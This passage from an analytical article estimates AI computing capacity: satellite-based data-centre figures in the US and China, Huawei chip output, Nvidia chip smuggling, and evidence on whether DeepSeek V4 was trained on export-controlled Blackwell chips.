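|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
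| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

On these figures, the fifth building would have ten times the computing power of the first while using the same amount of electricity. The last two buildings account for 78 per cent of the total computing power projected for 2028, but in May 2026 their plots were still empty. The projection depends mostly on what chips Google will be able to install two years later.

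Omaha is also one of the two places where Epoch could check its cooling model. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The close match confirms the estimate of cooling capacity, but not Epoch's conversion of that capacity into IT power or its choice of chips. Epoch estimates the building's IT power at 79 megawatts, much less than its towers could cool, presumably because some of them are spare.

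### Four sites compared

The choice of chips matters just as much in China. Epoch's entries for three Chinese sites give these figures:

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt | Assumed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | Google's own |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | Huawei 910C |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei 910C and 910B |
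| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 189 | Nvidia H20 |

The Alibaba site has almost exactly as much electrical power as Huawei's but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only two-fifths of the computing power. Epoch's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site uses H20s, chips that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. If the site uses Huawei's chips instead, the figure for its computing power should be about 80,000.

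Cottier and Bye (2026) explain the Horinger estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so they assumed that it holds ordinary servers and left it out. The other two have four finished buildings with a combined 286 megawatts. Epoch AI then assumed that the halls are about 76 per cent full, the rate reported for the whole district (*Huawei Horinger*).

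Three of the four buildings seem to be running. An image of one shows water vapour above a cooling tower. In other images, some fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. At Zhangbei, snow had settled in the fan holes of some chillers but not others. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it.

Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales at the time that Horinger has about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. That makes 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This range is wide, but it still supports their main conclusion that Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres and that Colossus 2, the largest in the world, has about 14 times its computing power.

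### Who uses the chips

None of this shows who is using the chips. Epoch labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative", although Google owns it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips at the Ulanqab site, but marks both as speculative. AI companies often rent computing power under secret contracts, and a building looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

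A data centre's users may be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, but noted that many of these systems can be used remotely. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions. According to American officials cited in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), Moonshot rented chips abroad while also buying advanced Nvidia chips.

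A complete count of the chips in China would therefore understate what Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would make cloud companies identify who rents from them. Such a rule would probably do more than better satellites to show how much computing power Chinese companies can use, but the records would go to the government, not to the public.

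### How many chips Huawei makes

Analysts can also estimate chip supply from factory production. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its chip shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia.

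To get the 2026 figure, Epoch worked out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips next to the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch added up four sources:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, which China can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
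| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. That figure supports Epoch's total, but not the split between the four sources, which Epoch calls uncertain.

Other estimates are much lower. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so this is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure is more than twice the top of that range.

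Some of the difference may come from the unit of measurement. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about a fifth as much work as a B300 with 8-bit numbers but about a seventh as much with 4-bit numbers, so an analyst who compares the chips at 4 bits will get a lower total for the same number of Huawei chips. Neither measure accounts for Huawei's less mature software, which probably makes the chips slower in practice.

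The definition of Chinese production matters even more. A third of the chips in Epoch's estimate depend on foreign memory. Counting only the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would give about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That lower figure is more useful for judging what China could make if its foreign supplies ran out, but Epoch's is better for judging what Huawei can deliver this year.

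*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with either estimate above. On Epoch's numbers, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. CFR must be starting from a much lower figure for Huawei or expecting extraordinary growth at Nvidia.

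Supply estimates also help check announcements. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. DeepSeek would need half of them, so the cluster will probably take a while to fill.

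### How many Nvidia chips smugglers brought in

Smuggled chips are harder to count because everyone involved is trying to hide them. Estimates through the end of 2025 have very wide ranges:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

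CNAS (2025) drew partly on advertisements, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate as its starting point for 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. The first followed CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by their likely sales. The second started with chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases.

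Epoch's central estimate is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's but includes only 23 per cent more chips. The rest of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer, faster models. All three estimates share some data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The largest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, so for every 100,000 H100-equivalents correctly identified as smuggled, the true total could be anywhere from 125,000 to a million. Epoch's central estimate of about 25 per cent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught at similar rates.

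The alleged cases are uncertain too. Two of the twelve account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diverted chips. In one, prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show that.

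China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since exporters who break American rules have a reason to lie about the destination. But countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country.

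### Which chips trained V4?

On 23 February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not allow companies to ship to China (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would remove technical signs of having used them. The official would not say how the government knew, or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

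DeepSeek released V4 two months later. The company's report on V3 had named the H800, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. The V4 report does not identify the chips DeepSeek used to train the model, as McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In 2025, when some people suspected that DeepSeek had really used H100s for V3, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* pointed out that the company would have had a reason to hide banned chips. But developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of which chips were used for at least 40 per cent of top models.

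That figure gives a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose a company that had used banned chips would stay silent 95 per cent of the time, and any other company 40 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 2.4, so silence would raise a 50 per cent probability that a company had used banned chips to about 70 per cent. The ratio could be higher for DeepSeek, because it had named its chips before. It could also be lower, because Beijing reportedly wanted V4 to run well on Huawei's chips, which might have made it awkward to admit using American hardware, even if legal.

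Better evidence came in November from the model itself. A model begins training as a set of random numbers, which a chip generates in many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on the kind of chip, and traces of the starting numbers survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for the settings that best reproduce those traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation, which includes the H800, so the method doesn't match every model to Blackwells. The researchers also confirmed the match for V4 Flash on real Blackwell chips.

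The finding has limits, and Unemployment Labs acknowledges the main one: the fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, which may not be the chip that did the training. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, adds that it doesn't show where the training happened, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. A company could have rented Blackwells in another country. The official's claim is really several claims, and the evidence for them varies:

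| Claim | Public evidence so far | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A Blackwell created V4's starting numbers | The fingerprint | Other researchers repeating the test on the public weights |
| Blackwells did the training | The fingerprint, indirectly, and DeepSeek's silence | DeepSeek's training logs |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | The official's statement | Photographs or serial numbers from inside the building |
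| Smugglers supplied them | Statements by American officials | Shipping records or a successful prosecution |

The first claim is probably true. If it is, the second is likely too, because a company with Blackwells would have little reason to use them only for the starting numbers. The public evidence for the other two claims is much weaker. V4's ability to run on Huawei chips is little evidence either way, since a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

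Satellite images are unlikely to show whether V4 Pro was trained on Blackwells. At 30 per cent of their top speed, about 1,300 of the chips could have done its pre-training, some 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, in two months. They would have needed two or three megawatts, about 1 per cent of the power at Ulanqab, and could have fitted into a corner of almost any large data centre. Estimates of smuggling can't rule out their use, because the margin of error is far larger than 1,300 chips. Procurement notices revealed the Chinese military's requests for Nvidia chips, but V4 Pro's developer is a private company and doesn't have to publish its purchases.
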